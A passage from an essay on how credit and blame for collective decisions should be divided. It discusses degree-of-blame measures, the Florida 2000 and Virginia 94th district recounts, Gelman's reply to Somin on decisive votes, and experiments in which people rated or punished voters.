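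Felsenthal and Machover's example of three yes voters is a better test, because the number of people stays the same and only the rule changes. Many people will agree with Felsenthal and Machover that each voter is more responsible when the rule requires unanimity. Having fewer people to share the responsibility can't explain that difference, so the scores reflect something besides the fallacy. Only the unanimity rule lets each voter block the proposal alone. That clearly affects how much control a voter had, but it is less clear that it affects guilt. If all three vote to do something cruel, it would be odd for one of them to ask for leniency because the other two could have outvoted a no.

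Braham and van Hees avoid part of this difficulty by not inferring blame directly from a measure of causation. In their example, a junior officer orders soldiers to execute a prisoner. A senior officer, whom the soldiers would have obeyed instead, stays silent, and the soldiers carry out the order. The order and the silence have equal causal shares, but the senior officer is more responsible because of their authority to stop the execution. Authority, initiative, gain and how freely someone acted can all affect responsibility, but a count of groups leaves them out.

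Braham and van Hees even think that someone can be to blame for a result without having contributed to it. Suppose that five voters have weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, with a quota of 51. The two largest voters and one of the small ones vote for a harmful proposal, and the other two vote against. The two largest reach the quota on their own with 55, and the small supporter could not have reached it with only one of them. The small supporter's vote therefore fails the NESS test and has a causal share of zero. It would have passed the test if another small voter had also voted yes. They suggest that a voter who could foresee the harm may still be to blame, since only luck kept the vote from contributing.

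*Responsibility and blame* allows for this kind of luck by defining a separate *degree of blame*, which is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person holding that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

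We can do the same calculation for the council that closed its hospital by 7–4. Each of the seven supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, since one other switch would have made their vote pivotal. If each had thought the other ten councillors equally likely to vote either way, averaging their responsibility over all possible tallies, including those in which the hospital stays open, gives a degree of blame of about 0.40. This figure would be the same had the vote turned out 6–5 or 11–0, so the size of the majority doesn't reduce a supporter's blame. But a councillor who had counted the votes beforehand and expected all ten colleagues to support closure would have a degree of blame of only 1/6. The patients might reasonably ask why being sure of winning should reduce that councillor's blame.

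## Recounts, lots and courts when the margin is a handful of votes

A council of eleven can count its votes without error, so there is an exact point at which one more yes passes a proposal, but an election with millions of ballots may have no such point. According to FairVote's *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023*, the 36 statewide recounts in the United States over that period shifted the margin between the top two candidates by an average of 551 votes. Nobody could be confident that a one-vote win in the first count would survive a second.

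However, the doubt applies only when the margin is very small. Just three of the 36 recounts changed the winner, and in all three the first count had put the candidates within 0.06 per cent of each other. In an election with six million votes, that is 3,600 votes.

### Florida's many totals

Florida decided the 2000 presidential election, and Bush's lead over Gore there varied with who counted and which ballots they included. The first count put him ahead by 1,784 votes. State law required a machine recount because the margin was under half a per cent, and this cut the lead to 327. After hand recounts in some counties and the arrival of absentee ballots from overseas, state officials certified him as the winner. His final official lead was 537 votes, according to the Federal Election Commission's *2000 Presidential General Election Results by State*.

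According to Justia's text of *Bush v. Gore* (2000), the Florida Supreme Court ordered officials on 8 December to include a net gain of 383 votes for Gore from two counties. This would have reduced Bush's lead to 154, although Bush disputed some of those votes. The court also ordered a statewide hand recount of ballots on which machines had found no vote for president. The US Supreme Court halted that recount the next day. On 12 December, seven of the nine justices agreed that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because standards for reading a ballot varied between counties and even between teams in the same county. Only five agreed that the recount should end.

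Eight news organisations later paid for a review of 175,010 ballots, which Brooks Jackson of FactCheck.org describes in *When the votes were recounted in Florida, who won the 2000 presidential election?* It found that Bush would probably still have won if the Supreme Court had let the recount continue. The Nation's *Bush and the Butterflies* puts his lead in that case at more than 400 votes, though an earlier newspaper review, reported by PBS NewsHour (2001), had put it at 1,665. Gore would probably have won by 42 to 171 votes if officials had recounted every disputed ballot in the state, but he never asked for that. The investigators differed slightly in how they read some ballots, and county officials could not produce as many as 2,200 others, which is more than any of these leads.

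By the certified total, no single ballot in Florida decided the result, though many sets of Bush voters could together have changed it. Any one of the five justices who ended the recount could have changed the ruling, but if the review was right, Bush would have won that recount anyway, so none of their votes changed who became president. The choice of which ballots to recount may have mattered more than any single vote by a citizen or a justice.

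### 11,608 votes each

In November 2017, the Republican David Yancey led the Democrat Shelly Simonds by ten votes in the 94th district of Virginia's House of Delegates. A recount on 19 December gave Simonds a one-vote win. In a Reason blog post, *Every Vote Does Count*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin agreed that every vote had made a difference in this race. He soon had to update the post because a court had changed the result.

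The court had accepted one more ballot, on which the voter had filled in the bubbles for both candidates, drawn a line through the one for Simonds, and chosen Republicans in the statewide races. The Washington Post's *Virginia court tosses one-vote victory that briefly ended GOP majority in House* reports that two officials, one chosen by each side, had agreed to discard it during the recount. The Republican side's official, a civics teacher, regretted this and wrote to the judges. After two hours of deliberation, the judges gave the vote to Yancey, which tied the race at 11,608 votes each. The Associated Press report *In the latest twist* (Finley and Suderman, 2017) notes that they refused a request from Simonds's lawyers to review a ballot from another precinct.

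Virginia law settles such ties by lot. In January 2018, officials put each name in a film canister, placed the canisters in a ceramic bowl and drew Yancey's. The Christian Science Monitor's *Republican wins drawing in Virginia to decide political majority of House* reports that the draw gave Republicans a 51–49 majority, whereas a win for Simonds would have split the chamber 50–50.

The disputed ballot was no more decisive than any other ballot for Yancey, since Simonds would have won by one if any single one of them had been missing. It became famous because the judges ruled on it after everyone knew the rest of the tally, much as McCain's vote stood out from the other 50 against repeal. The seat stood out for a similar reason. The Republicans would have lost their majority if they had lost any of their 51 seats, but this was the one still in doubt.

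Once Yancey had won the draw, each of his 11,608 votes was pivotal, because he would have lost outright if any one of those voters had stayed at home. None of Simonds's votes was pivotal, because she lost the draw, even though each had raised her chance of winning from zero to one half, as each of Yancey's had raised his. Any Simonds supporter who had stayed at home could have elected her by voting.

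The tie itself may have resulted from local officials' errors, which led 26 people to vote in the wrong district, according to Governing's *How a 26-Voter Mistake Could Have Cost Virginia Democrats a Pivotal Race*. They lived in a precinct that heavily favoured Democrats, so Simonds might well have won with their votes. The state's elections commissioner confirmed that errors had occurred but did not say how many voters they affected, according to Associated Press' *Wrongly assigned residents found in tight Va. House district* (2018).

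### Somin's objection

Somin compares a vote to a lottery ticket, and puts the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election at about 1 in 60 million. According to an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him, even this may be too high, because if a major election came down to one vote, the losing side would go to court and the judges might decide the winner. A citizen who votes to break a tie would then never get the chance to do so.

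*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) answers this in an appendix prompted by Florida. It replaces the exact point at which the winner changes with a grey area in which each candidate has some chance of being declared the winner. A vote then matters if it raises its candidate's chance, even if it never decides the result by itself.

Suppose that candidate A is sure to win with a true lead of 500 votes or more, and sure to lose if behind by 500 or more. Between those points, A's chance of being declared the winner rises evenly from 0 to 1. The band is 1,000 votes wide, so each additional vote for A within it raises the chance by 0.001. Suppose also that, before the election, about 200,000 different margins are equally likely, from a heavy defeat to a comfortable win. The margin then has a 1 in 200 chance of falling in the band, and the expected effect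 of one more vote for A is

1/200 × 0.001 = 1/200,000

If officials could count perfectly, a vote would matter at only one margin, where it would change A's chance of winning from 0 to 1. (For simplicity, this treats a tie as a defeat for A.) The chance of that exact margin is 1 in 200,000, so the vote's expected effect is the same as before. The expected benefit, which is that effect multiplied by the difference in value between the candidates, is also the same.

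The chance need not rise evenly:

| How a result inside the band is settled | Number of margins at which one more vote for A matters | Increase in A's chance at each | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect count | 1 | 1 | 1 in 200,000 |
| A's chance rises evenly | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Coin toss for any margin in the band | 2 | 1/2 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Judges who always favour A | 1 | 1 | 1 in 200,000 |

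With the coin toss, a vote matters only at the two edges of the band, where it either gets A into the toss or makes the toss unnecessary. The same is true if the court orders a new election that both sides are equally likely to win. John Q (2004), in *An afterthought on Bush vs Gore*, thinks an Australian court would probably have ordered a new election in Florida's circumstances. If the judges always favour A, only the vote that brings A into the band matters.

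The answer is always the same because A's chance of winning has to rise from 0 to 1 between a clear defeat and a clear win, so the increases from each additional vote add up to one however the courts behave. Somin may be right that judges would settle any election within a few hundred votes, but voters still determine whether the election gets that close and, often, how strong each side's case is.

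### When the reply fails

The calculation assumes that every margin in the band is about equally likely, which requires the forecast's error to be much larger than the band's width. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a band half a percentage point either side of 50 per cent and a forecast accurate to within about two points. In a state with six million voters, a two-point error in one candidate's share shifts the margin by 240,000 votes, so a band of 1,000 votes is tiny by comparison.

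Gelman and colleagues examined elections to state legislatures, Congress and the presidency, as well as national elections in Europe, and found that percentage margins hardly shrink as the number of voters grows. They attribute this to swings in opinion that move many voters at once. If people voted by tossing coins, larger electorates would produce proportionally closer results, which would make forecasts more precise.

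Somin's objection would be strong against a voter with a very precise forecast. Suppose someone knew that A's true margin would be one of the 100 values closest to a tie, all equally likely. One more vote would have a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the election if the count were perfect, but it would raise A's chance of winning by only 1 in 1,000 with the 1,000-vote band. Nobody knows this much before a large election, though the lawyers in a recount might know it after voting has ended.

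The band can also be much wider than counting errors would suggest. *Some Statistics concerning the Austrian Presidential Election 2016* (Neuwirth and Schachermayer, 2016) discusses a runoff that Alexander Van der Bellen won by 30,863 votes. Austria's constitutional court found procedural violations, such as opening envelopes too early, in the counting of 77,769 votes. It ordered a new election because these irregularities could have reversed the result, although Neuwirth and Schachermayer calculate that the probability of this was "ridiculously low". If courts annul elections on this basis, the band may extend tens of thousands of votes on either side of a tie, and treating all the margins inside it as equally likely becomes a much rougher approximation.

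Finally, the reply assumes that a clear enough majority always wins. A commenter on Gelman's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* imagines an intelligence officer who discovers, the day before an election, that foreign agents control the voting machines in Florida. The officer's estimated chance of casting a decisive vote should fall to zero, however close the polls are. If the officer thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that someone had fixed the result, the expected effect of a vote would fall by a tenth.

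### What a raised chance does to credit

The 1,000-vote model works well for someone deciding whether to vote, but its implications for credit afterwards are less clear. Suppose A's true margin gave A a 0.7 chance of being declared the winner, and A won. Without one particular supporter's vote, the chance would have been 0.699. Did that vote decide the election?

Perhaps the number 0.7 reflects only our ignorance. For example, the scanners might have made certain errors that they would also have made without this vote. In that case the vote either was or was not pivotal, and the chance that it was, given that A won, is 0.001/0.7, or 1 in 700. *Does my vote matter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes roughly this view, arguing that recounts affect your chance of knowing that you helped to decide an election, but not your chance of doing so.

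But if the result depended on a random draw, then without this vote there would have been a different draw, with a 0.699 chance of success. There is probably no fact about how that other draw would have turned out. We can say that the vote made A's victory slightly more likely, but not whether A would have won without it.

Real disputes combine both kinds of uncertainty. The line through Simonds's bubble was on the ballot whether or not anyone noticed it. But if one more Simonds supporter had voted, that ballot could no longer have produced a tie, and there may be no answer to how the three judges would then have read it.

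Goldman's argument that every vote for the winner is a cause assumes that some set of votes is always sufficient for the result. In Virginia's 94th district, Yancey's votes were not sufficient without the draw. If the draw is added to the set, each of his votes passes the NESS test, but so does the draw. Alternatively, one can give voters credit for raising their candidate's chance of winning. This treats Yancey's and Simonds's voters alike, which seems fairer, though it gives Simonds's voters credit for a win that didn't happen.

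### Does a bigger majority matter?

The size of a win generally has no effect on what the winner can achieve in office. People in safe seats sometimes hope that their votes will at least affect that size. On the *mandate* theory, every vote helps a little, because a politician who wins by more can get more done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing work by Robert Dahl and Hans Noel, reports that political scientists have tested this theory extensively and now roundly reject it.

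*Yes, it can be rational to vote in presidential elections*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests more modestly that the national popular vote can affect the *perception* of a mandate. That may be true, but if the perception made much difference to what presidents could do, researchers should have detected the effect. The research provides less evidence about how winners choose to behave, so Nick's worry that a terrible candidate who wins by a landslide may behave worse remains open.

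The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed a variant in which a large majority changes the kind of mandate a politician has. A *delegate* should do what constituents want, while a *trustee* may do what seems best. The encyclopedia objects that, if a politician becomes a trustee at some particular number of votes, a single vote is so unlikely to be decisive that its expected benefit is less than a penny, even if the change is worth a trillion dollars. This is too pessimistic, because it requires the chance of casting the decisive vote to be below 1 in 100 trillion. A chance that low makes sense only if the threshold is far from any likely result or the forecast is implausibly precise. At 1 in 100 million, the expected benefit would be $10,000. The better objection is that nobody has shown that such a threshold exists, or that crossing it is worth anything like a trillion dollars.

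The size of the margin matters when it is small enough to dispute. *Does my vote matter* points out that each additional vote for a candidate who is narrowly ahead makes it more likely that a recount will end early or never begin. Al Franken won Minnesota's 2008 Senate election by 312 votes, after a recount and lawsuits that delayed his arrival in the Senate by about six months. A few thousand more votes for him might have prevented that delay.

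## How people assign credit and blame for votes in experiments

Arguments about who caused a result often appeal to what people would ordinarily say, as Chockler and Halpern do in defending their measure of responsibility. Psychologists have tested such claims by describing votes to people and asking how responsible each voter was. Economists have run experiments in which people made worse off by a vote could pay to reduce the voters' earnings.

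### Rating the members of a committee

Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, recruited 208 Americans online and described to them committees of three or five members, each a Democrat or a Republican. Each committee voted on a policy that one of the parties supported. The researchers varied the members' parties, their votes and the number of yes votes needed. They excluded cases in which most members voted against their own party, which left 170 situations. Each participant saw 17 of them and rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible a particular member was for the policy passing or failing. Participants rated only members who had voted for the winning option, so the study doesn't show whether people assign any responsibility to the losing side.

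Ratings rose as a vote came closer to being pivotal, as measured by Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. They also depended on how many other members had voted the same way. In the fullest statistical model, raising a member's degree of responsibility from 1/5 to 1 adds about 12 points to the rating, while voting alone in a committee of five, instead of with everyone else, adds about 22 points.

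Suppose one committee of five needs all five votes to pass a policy and gets them, while another needs only one vote and gets exactly one. Every yes vote is pivotal in both committees, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each of these voters a score of 1. Participants thought the lone supporter was more responsible.

Gerstenberg and colleagues attribute this to surprise. People expect members to vote like their colleagues, so a vote that differs is surprising. But the ratings could also be explained by how people divide responsibility. The researchers measured how expected a vote was by the fraction of the committee that voted the same way. A smaller fraction also means fewer people share responsibility, so participants who thought of responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided would have given similar ratings.

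The members' parties provide better evidence that surprise matters. When a policy failed, participants held members who voted against it slightly more responsible if they belonged to the party that supported it. The pie can't explain this difference, because both groups cast the same vote. The difference also fits the attention that McCain's vote received.

When a policy passed, the parties made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that a second consideration, which they call *criticality*, was pulling the other way. Criticality is how much a result depended on a person before anyone acted:

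criticality = 1 − (chance of the result without this person's support) / (chance with it)

Suppose a policy needs one yes vote, and Jack has a 75 per cent chance of supporting it and Bill a 25 per cent chance. Without Jack's vote the policy has a 25 per cent chance of passing, and with it the policy is sure to pass, so Jack's criticality is 0.75. Bill's is 0.25. Jack is more critical whether both vote no or both vote yes, but his vote is the more surprising one if both vote no, and Bill's is if both vote yes.

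Criticality also helps explain an earlier result from some of the same researchers, who asked participants about two-person teams in which both members had failed at a task. When the team needed only one success, each failure was pivotal. When it needed two, neither failure was pivotal, because the other member had also failed, and Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each member a responsibility of only 1/2. Yet participants held each member more responsible when the team needed two successes.

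The committee ratings also show that people assign some responsibility to voters whose votes were redundant. The model predicts a rating of about 45 out of 100 for a member of a unanimous committee of five that needed only one yes vote. Under the but-for test, this member has no responsibility, and under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the member's responsibility is 1/5. The NESS test correctly implies that people will see such a vote as a contribution, but it doesn't explain why they rate it lower than a pivotal one.

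Halpern, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg returned to the subject in a 2021 paper with Langenhoff and Wiegmann. They predicted people's judgments of responsibility from what an action suggests about someone's character and from its role in causing the outcome. Separating the two is useful because a surprising vote may reveal a lot about the voter without contributing more to the result than the other votes.

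### Voters who influence other voters

In these committees, nobody's vote affected anyone else's. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, asked 50 people about a club of five that decides proposals by majority. In some votes, one or two members could see how another member had voted. Participants rated everyone in the majority from 0 to 10.

| Member | Average rating |
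|---|---|
| Others could see this member's vote, and the member knew it | 8.34 |
| Could see another member's vote | 8.17 |
| Others could see this member's vote, but the member didn't know | 7.90 |
| Voted independently | 7.57 |

All the votes had equal weight, so a measure based only on the tally would give everyone in the majority the same score. Participants gave extra responsibility to people whose votes might have swayed others. Oddly, it made no clear difference whether the people who saw the votes copied them. Some participants apparently thought these observers had more control over the result because they knew more when they voted.

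In another experiment with 50 people, some members were mentors who advised others before a private vote. Ratings averaged 8.29 for mentors, 7.32 for independent voters and 7.14 for members who received advice. This time, ratings did depend on whether people followed the advice, with mentors averaging 8.47 when all their mentees voted as they did and 7.86 when none did. The high ratings for influential voters held up when Hu and colleagues reanalysed the data with a more cautious statistical model, but the differences between independent and influenced voters did not.

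The size of the majority hardly mattered in the first experiment. Each additional vote for the proposal lowered a supporter's rating by about 0.07, so the difference between a 3–2 win and a 5–0 win was about 0.14 on a ten-point scale. In the 2015 model, the same change lowers the rating by about 21 points out of 100, or roughly fifteen times as much relative to the scale. Perhaps diagrams showing who could see whose vote drew attention away from the tally. How much people feel that a large majority reduces each voter's responsibility seems to depend heavily on how researchers present the vote.

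### Paying to punish the voters

*Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) used real money for both the votes and the blame, unlike studies in which people rate an imaginary committee. The researchers divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of three voters and three recipients. The voters decided by majority how to divide 30 points, each worth three Swiss francs. A fair division gave everyone five points, while an unfair one gave each voter nine and each recipient one. The voters chose one after another, and everyone could see their choices. One recipient, picked at random, could then give up a point to deduct up to seven from the voters, but did not receive the deducted points.

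Each recipient decided in advance how to respond to all eight possible patterns of votes. The researchers were interested in the voter who cast the second vote for the unfair division, which completed its majority. They call this voter "pivotal", as Shapley and Shubik do. When the votes are cast in the order unfair, fair, unfair, both unfair votes are pivotal in the but-for sense, since changing either one would have changed the result. Any difference in how recipients treat these two voters must therefore come from the order of voting.

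On average, the voter who completed an unfair majority lost 2.12 points, and the other voter in that majority lost 1.72. Voters who cast a third unfair vote after the result was settled lost 0.86 points, and those who voted fairly lost 0.15.

The difference between the first two figures comes mainly from cases in which the completing voter voted last and could break a tie either way. When the first two voters both chose the unfair division, recipients punished them about equally. The second voter had less control than a last voter facing a tie, because a fair vote would only have left the decision to the last voter. In this experiment, 71 per cent of last voters who faced a tie chose the unfair division.

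Recipients also punished voters whose votes had no effect on the result. A first voter who chose the unfair division and was outvoted by the other two still lost an average of 1.33 points. A last voter who chose the unfair division after the other two had already decided the result lost 0.86 points if they had also voted unfairly, and 0.92 if they had voted fairly. In these cases, recipients seem to have been punishing the choice itself, largely regardless of whether it was on the winning side. This supports Brennan and Sayre-McCord's suggestion that much of the blame we direct at voters would remain if their side had lost.

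Bartling and colleagues found that whether someone voted unfairly explains 24 per cent of the variation in punishment and whether they completed an unfair majority explains 12 per cent, each taken alone. Completing the majority still added about 0.4 points of punishment after they controlled for the vote itself, the voter's chance to affect the result and the result.

When the unfair division won, recipients took a total of about four points from the three voters, whether two or all three of them had voted for it. This looks like support for equal shares, but the rules of the game encourage a similar total in both cases. A recipient who paid one point could deduct up to seven in total, and deducting seven cost no more than deducting one. Recipients were therefore dividing a limited amount of punishment, so we can't infer from the pattern that they thought of responsibility as a fixed amount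 to divide.

### The first unfair vote

Researchers in Konstanz later repeated the game with five voters and five recipients. When recipients could only punish, the voter who completed an unfair majority again lost the most, an average of 1.52 points, compared with 1.18 for the first unfair voter and 0.99 for the second. When recipients could only reward, they gave slightly more to the voter who completed a fair majority than to the two before. When they could do both, completing the majority made no significant difference. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, notes that these recipients also followed different strategies. Some concentrated on the voter who completed the majority, others punished unfair choices in general, and many punished little or not at all.

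Kraus's own version of the three-voter game, with 270 participants in Hamburg in 2020, had a different result. When the unfair division won, the first person to vote for it lost an average of 2.30 points and the completing voter only 1.82. The table compares the average punishment in the two cities:

| Order of votes | Zurich: first unfair voter | Zurich: completing voter | Hamburg: first unfair voter | Hamburg: completing voter |
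|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair, unfair, unfair | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Unfair, unfair, fair | 1.86 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Unfair, fair, unfair | 1.68 | 2.39 | 2.67 | 2.01 |
| Fair, unfair, unfair | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2.64 | 1.58 |

Kraus had already described the same design and similar main results in a doctoral thesis, *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making* (2023). The thesis and the paper almost certainly report the same experiment, so they should count as a single failure to find the Zurich pattern.

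The Hamburg experiment differed from the Zurich one in several ways. Participants played six rounds and responded to actual votes, instead of deciding in advance how to respond to every possible pattern of votes. One of the two divisions was preselected and counted as a voter's choice if the voter did nothing for 30 seconds. In some sessions, people with better school-leaving grades became the voters. Participants thought this much less legitimate than choosing voters at random, but the selection method had no significant effect on punishment.

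The preselected option seemed to matter. When it was the unfair division, the first unfair voter lost 2.40 points and the completing voter lost 1.53. When it was the fair division, they lost 2.25 and 1.98, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recipients may have been more lenient towards a completing voter who could have been going along with the default.

The voters in Hamburg were also much fairer. There, 54 of 270 group decisions, or 20 per cent, produced the unfair division, compared with 67 per cent in Zurich. Kraus suggests that this may have affected people's sense of what deserved punishment. Where most people vote fairly, the first unfair vote breaks a norm, and later unfair voters can point to it as an example.

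This explanation is more plausible than one based on how much each vote affected the result. When the votes went fair, unfair, unfair, the chance of an unfair result was 7 per cent after the first vote, 36 per cent after the second and 100 per cent after the last, judging by how often Hamburg voters chose each option. The last vote raised the chance most, but recipients took more from the second voter. The exact difference is uncertain because this order occurred in only 15 group decisions.

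In a regression on the Hamburg data that includes all the motives together, completing an unfair majority still adds about one point to a voter's punishment, so the results don't show that people ignore the completing vote. Being the first to choose an unfair division that wins adds about 0.7. These estimates can't be compared directly with the difference between the two averages, because the regression also separates out the effect of being the first unfair voter, whichever division wins.

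### Who put the proposal to a vote?

In the Zurich and Hamburg games, the researchers chose the two options. In a real committee, somebody usually decides what the members will vote on. Caputo and Duch (2024), in *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution*, added this step to the three-voter game. Their experiment in Oxford had 60 participants and 30 rounds. Besides the 9–1 and 5–5 divisions, it included a third that gave each voter seven points and each recipient three. One of the three voters, picked at random, chose which two divisions to put to the vote.

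Recipients punished proposers who made a fair result impossible by leaving out the 5–5 division, even if those proposers then voted for the better of the two remaining options. These proposers lost an average of 1.29 points, compared with 0.31 for other voters who cast the same vote. When the 5–5 division was on the ballot, proposers lost no more than other voters who had supported it.

Completing the majority had no significant effect on whether recipients punished someone. Twelve combinations of proposal and voting order led to the less fair option winning, and the voter who completed the majority lost the most in only three of them. The experiment had 60 participants and some combinations came up only a few times, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the effect of proposing an unfair choice was large enough to see clearly.

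This is consistent with earlier experiments by Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson (2015), in *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*. In these, one group member proposed a division, and all the members voted at once, with unequal numbers of votes. Recipients punished mainly the proposer and the member with the most votes. According to Caputo and Duch, recipients largely ignored veto power. This fits poorly with the but-for view, because a member with a veto is always pivotal when an unfair division passes.

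Theories of credit based only on how people voted can't distinguish a proposer from anyone else on the same side, so they miss the influence of making the proposal. One could apply the but-for test to the proposal instead of the vote, and ask what would have happened if the proposer had put the fair division on the ballot. The recipients seem to have asked something like this.

### What voters do when the decision is theirs

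If people expect to be blamed for completing an unfair majority, they may try to leave the deciding vote to somebody else. In the Zurich experiment, each voter also decided in advance how to vote in every position. Of the 72 voters, 43 always chose the unfair division when they voted last and the first two votes were split. Nine of these 43 chose the fair division when they voted second after an unfair first vote. These nine evidently preferred the unfair result but let the last voter decide it.

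After an unfair first vote, second voters who chose the fair division also earned more, averaging 7.75 points compared with 7.10 for those who completed the unfair majority. The nine may therefore have been avoiding punishment rather than guilt. However, 16 of the 72 voters were willing to add a third unfair vote after two others had settled the result, although they could gain nothing by it and might lose points.

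Sharing a decision can also make people more willing to do harm. Bartling and colleagues describe an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which a person could take ten euros and have a mouse killed, or take nothing and save it. In another version, eight people chose at the same time, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money. People were more willing to take the money if they thought their own choice was less likely to decide whether the mice died.

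In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on whether to do something immoral. More people voted for it when the rule required more votes, even when their own vote was certain to decide the outcome. This is hard to explain if people were reasoning only about the effects of their own choices. The researchers interpret it partly as guilt sharing, which is the pie fallacy applied to one's own guilt.

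Being pivotal sometimes makes people more willing to act rather than more reluctant. Davenport and Winet found in 2022 that people whose vote could decide whether a group punished someone were more likely to vote for punishment than people whose vote could not. People may feel that they have failed if they leave a wrong unpunished, but not if they pass up a chance to divide money in their own favour.

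### Whether the blame is deserved

Bartling and colleagues say their results confirm Shapley and Shubik's assumption that the completing voter "is given credit" for a decision. But Shapley and Shubik's index averages over every possible order of voters, and doesn't predict that people will blame whoever completed a particular majority. Even in Zurich, when the votes were unfair, fair, unfair, the completing voter received only about 58 per cent of the total punishment.

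Tuck's view describes how people respond no better, because it gives no credit to a vote cast after the decisive threshold, and recipients deducted 0.86 points for such a vote. Goldman's view that all the winning votes have equal standing can't explain why they deducted more, 2.12 points, for a completing vote. Halpern's suggestion that causes are better or worse depending on what is normal fits more of the evidence, including the surprising votes in the 2015 study and perhaps the first unfair votes in Hamburg. But it doesn't explain why recipients punished people who voted unfairly and lost, because those votes caused no unfair result.

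Tuck and Goldman could reply that they were asking which votes brought about a result, not trying to predict punishment. The recipients may have had other reasons to take points, such as anger at a greedy choice or a wish to reduce the voters' advantage. Most of these experiments measured blame for a bad result. The Konstanz rewards suggest that people treat credit similarly, but only one experiment in this group tested credit with money.

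How people assign blame also doesn't establish whom they ought to blame. In the order unfair, fair, unfair, the last voter deserves more blame than the first if the Zurich recipients were right, and less if the Hamburg recipients were. One could argue that both groups were right about their own voters, because breaking a norm is worse where most people observe it. That is a moral argument, and we can't judge it by the number of points people deducted.

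Ordinary judgments are still some evidence, since philosophers rely on them when they test a theory against cases like two gunmen or ten people pushing a car. Defenders of a theory that conflicts with nearly everyone's considered judgment need to explain the conflict. A conflict with judgments that change with the presentation of the vote or a preselected option is less troubling. The hospital's patients might be angriest with the councillor who cast the sixth vote for closure. To show that this councillor deserves more blame than the fifth, they would have to point to something the sixth did, knew or intended that the fifth did not.
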